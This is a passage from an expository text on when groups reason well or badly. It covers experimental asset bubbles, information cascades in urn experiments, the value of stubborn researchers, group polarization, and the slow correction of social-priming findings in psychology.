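Smith's own later experiments show that prices can rise well above an asset's value when traders buy it to sell again. In 1988 he, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams set up markets for an asset that lasted 15 periods. In a typical design, each unit paid its owner a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents at the end of every period, with equal chances, and was worthless after the last one. The average dividend was 24 cents, so a unit was worth 15 × 24 cents = $3.60 at the start, $1.92 by the eighth period and 24 cents in the last. Although the traders knew how the dividends worked, the price rose well above this value and then crashed in 14 of the 22 experiments.

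A trader who pays $5 for an asset worth $3 may not be making a mistake, because someone else might then buy it for $6. In 2001 Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott ruled out this explanation in an experiment by forbidding buyers to resell. Bubbles still appeared, and some people paid more than the asset could possibly return, so at least some of the overpricing was due to error.

Bubbles in experimental markets shrink with practice, and when a group trades in the same market for a third time, prices usually stay close to the true value. Martin Dufwenberg, Tobias Lindqvist and Evan Moore reported in 2005 that even a minority of experienced traders could greatly reduce a bubble among beginners. But when Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Vernon Smith raised the amount of cash and made the dividends more uncertain, experienced traders produced bubbles again.

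Smith's two kinds of market differ in who loses money from a mistake, and when. In his early markets, a buyer who paid too much lost money at once, whereas a buyer in a bubble makes money for as long as others go on making the same mistake. In a large financial market, people who see that a share is overpriced can sometimes profit by betting that it will fall, and if enough of them do, the price comes down. When an employee chooses a bad insurance plan, nobody can make money by betting against that choice. The insurer gains from the mistake, and a competitor would have to spend money explaining it to win the customer.

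### When individuals and groups come apart

In 2011 the philosophers Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks defended what they called the independence thesis, that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals can form a rational one. They supported it with mathematical models in which researchers repeatedly choose among methods of unknown quality and learn from one another's results. Gode and Sunder's programs are an extreme example of poor reasoners that do well together. Cases in which good reasoners do badly together are easy to construct.

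Suppose one urn contains two red balls and a blue one, and another two blue balls and a red one. An experimenter picks an urn at random. People take turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and announce which urn they think it is. Each hears all the earlier announcements, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by their own draw. If the urn is the mostly blue one, there is one chance in nine that the first two people both draw red and say so. Even if the third person then draws blue, she has evidence of two reds and one blue, which makes the odds two to one in favour of the mostly red urn, so it is rational for her to say red. The fourth person therefore learns nothing about her draw from her announcement, so he and everyone after him are in the same position.

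Suppose people take turns guessing which of two urns is in use. Each person privately draws a ball that points to the right urn two-thirds of the time, then announces a guess. If the first two guesses agree, the third person should follow them whatever their own draw, and so should everyone after. Economists call this an *information cascade*. If the first two guesses differ, they cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first, so the group ends up in a wrong cascade one time in five. A hundred people who pooled their draws would almost never be wrong. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the experiment in 1997 and found that cascades, some of them wrong, formed in most of the rounds in which they could. Every member of such a group can reason perfectly by Bayes' rule, and the group still fails because the announcements stop carrying information about the draws.

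A stubborn person can rescue a group from a similar trap. Suppose that a hospital's usual treatment cures half of the patients, and that a new one cures 60 per cent, though nobody knows this yet. The doctors try the new treatment on ten patients and drop it if fewer than five recover. That happens about one time in six, and because no more evidence comes in, the doctors never learn that they were unlucky. But if one doctor gives the new treatment to another hundred patients whatever the early results, and the others reconsider once they have all 110 results, the hospital ends up with the worse treatment less than one time in a hundred.

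As far as anyone can tell from the first ten results, the stubborn doctor is not doing the best for her next patient. If the new treatment cured only 40 per cent, she would cure about ten fewer patients than with the old one. The gain also depends on the other doctors seeing her results and being willing to change their minds.

Zollman studied a more realistic model of this kind in 2010. He found that strong initial opinions helped when everyone saw everyone else's results, because they kept people from abandoning a good idea too early. But when researchers held strong opinions and also saw little of one another's work, they took far too long to agree. His historical example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers gave it up after 1954, when Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in samples from more than a thousand patients. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the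 theory in the 1980s, and it turned out to be correct.

### When groups fail to correct their members

Discussion does little good when everyone already agrees. Each member adds reasons for the shared view, nobody looks for its flaws, and all of them leave more convinced than they came. In a 2007 study by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, groups from two Colorado cities discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Mercier and Sperber think such results are specific to artificial settings, because people who agree seldom start a debate. That may be true, but people who agree do spend a lot of time telling each other why they are right. Mercier (2025) says in *Reasoning and Argumentation* that discussion helps when members share a goal but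 disagree about something. Members of a political party before an election share a goal, but the party often discourages disagreement.

Averaging relies on people making their estimates independently, which they don't do when they copy each other. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues had people answer factual questions several times, and let some of them see other participants' estimates between attempts. Among those who saw them, estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate on average, and people grew more confident. This fits what happened in the silent classes in Lyon, where students could copy a right answer but had no reason to prefer it to a wrong one.

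Group members who argue and think independently still need to find out when they are wrong. The traders in Smith's asset markets learned from the crash because it came within the hour. Asylum judges have colleagues, written rules and appeals, but nobody routinely tells them that they are less likely to grant a claim after granting the previous one. Advice helps little if the adviser has had no better feedback.

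Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, add two conditions about incentives. Errors tend to grow when people gain by reinforcing what others do, as buyers do in a bubble, and to shrink when people gain by doing the opposite. If too many drivers take a supposed short cut, for example, anyone who notices will save time by avoiding it. Institutions can also go wrong when they reward a poor substitute for what they want. If a hospital ranks surgeons by their patients' death rates, the surgeons may refuse the sickest patients.

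Psychology itself was slow to correct its findings on social priming. Sixteen years passed between Bargh's experiment on slow walking and the best-known failure to repeat it. Journals preferred new and surprising findings and seldom printed failed replications, so researchers who couldn't reproduce a result had little reason to write up the failure, and others were unlikely to hear of it. Psychologists began to correct the record when some of them organised large joint replications and more journals agreed to publish studies whatever their results.
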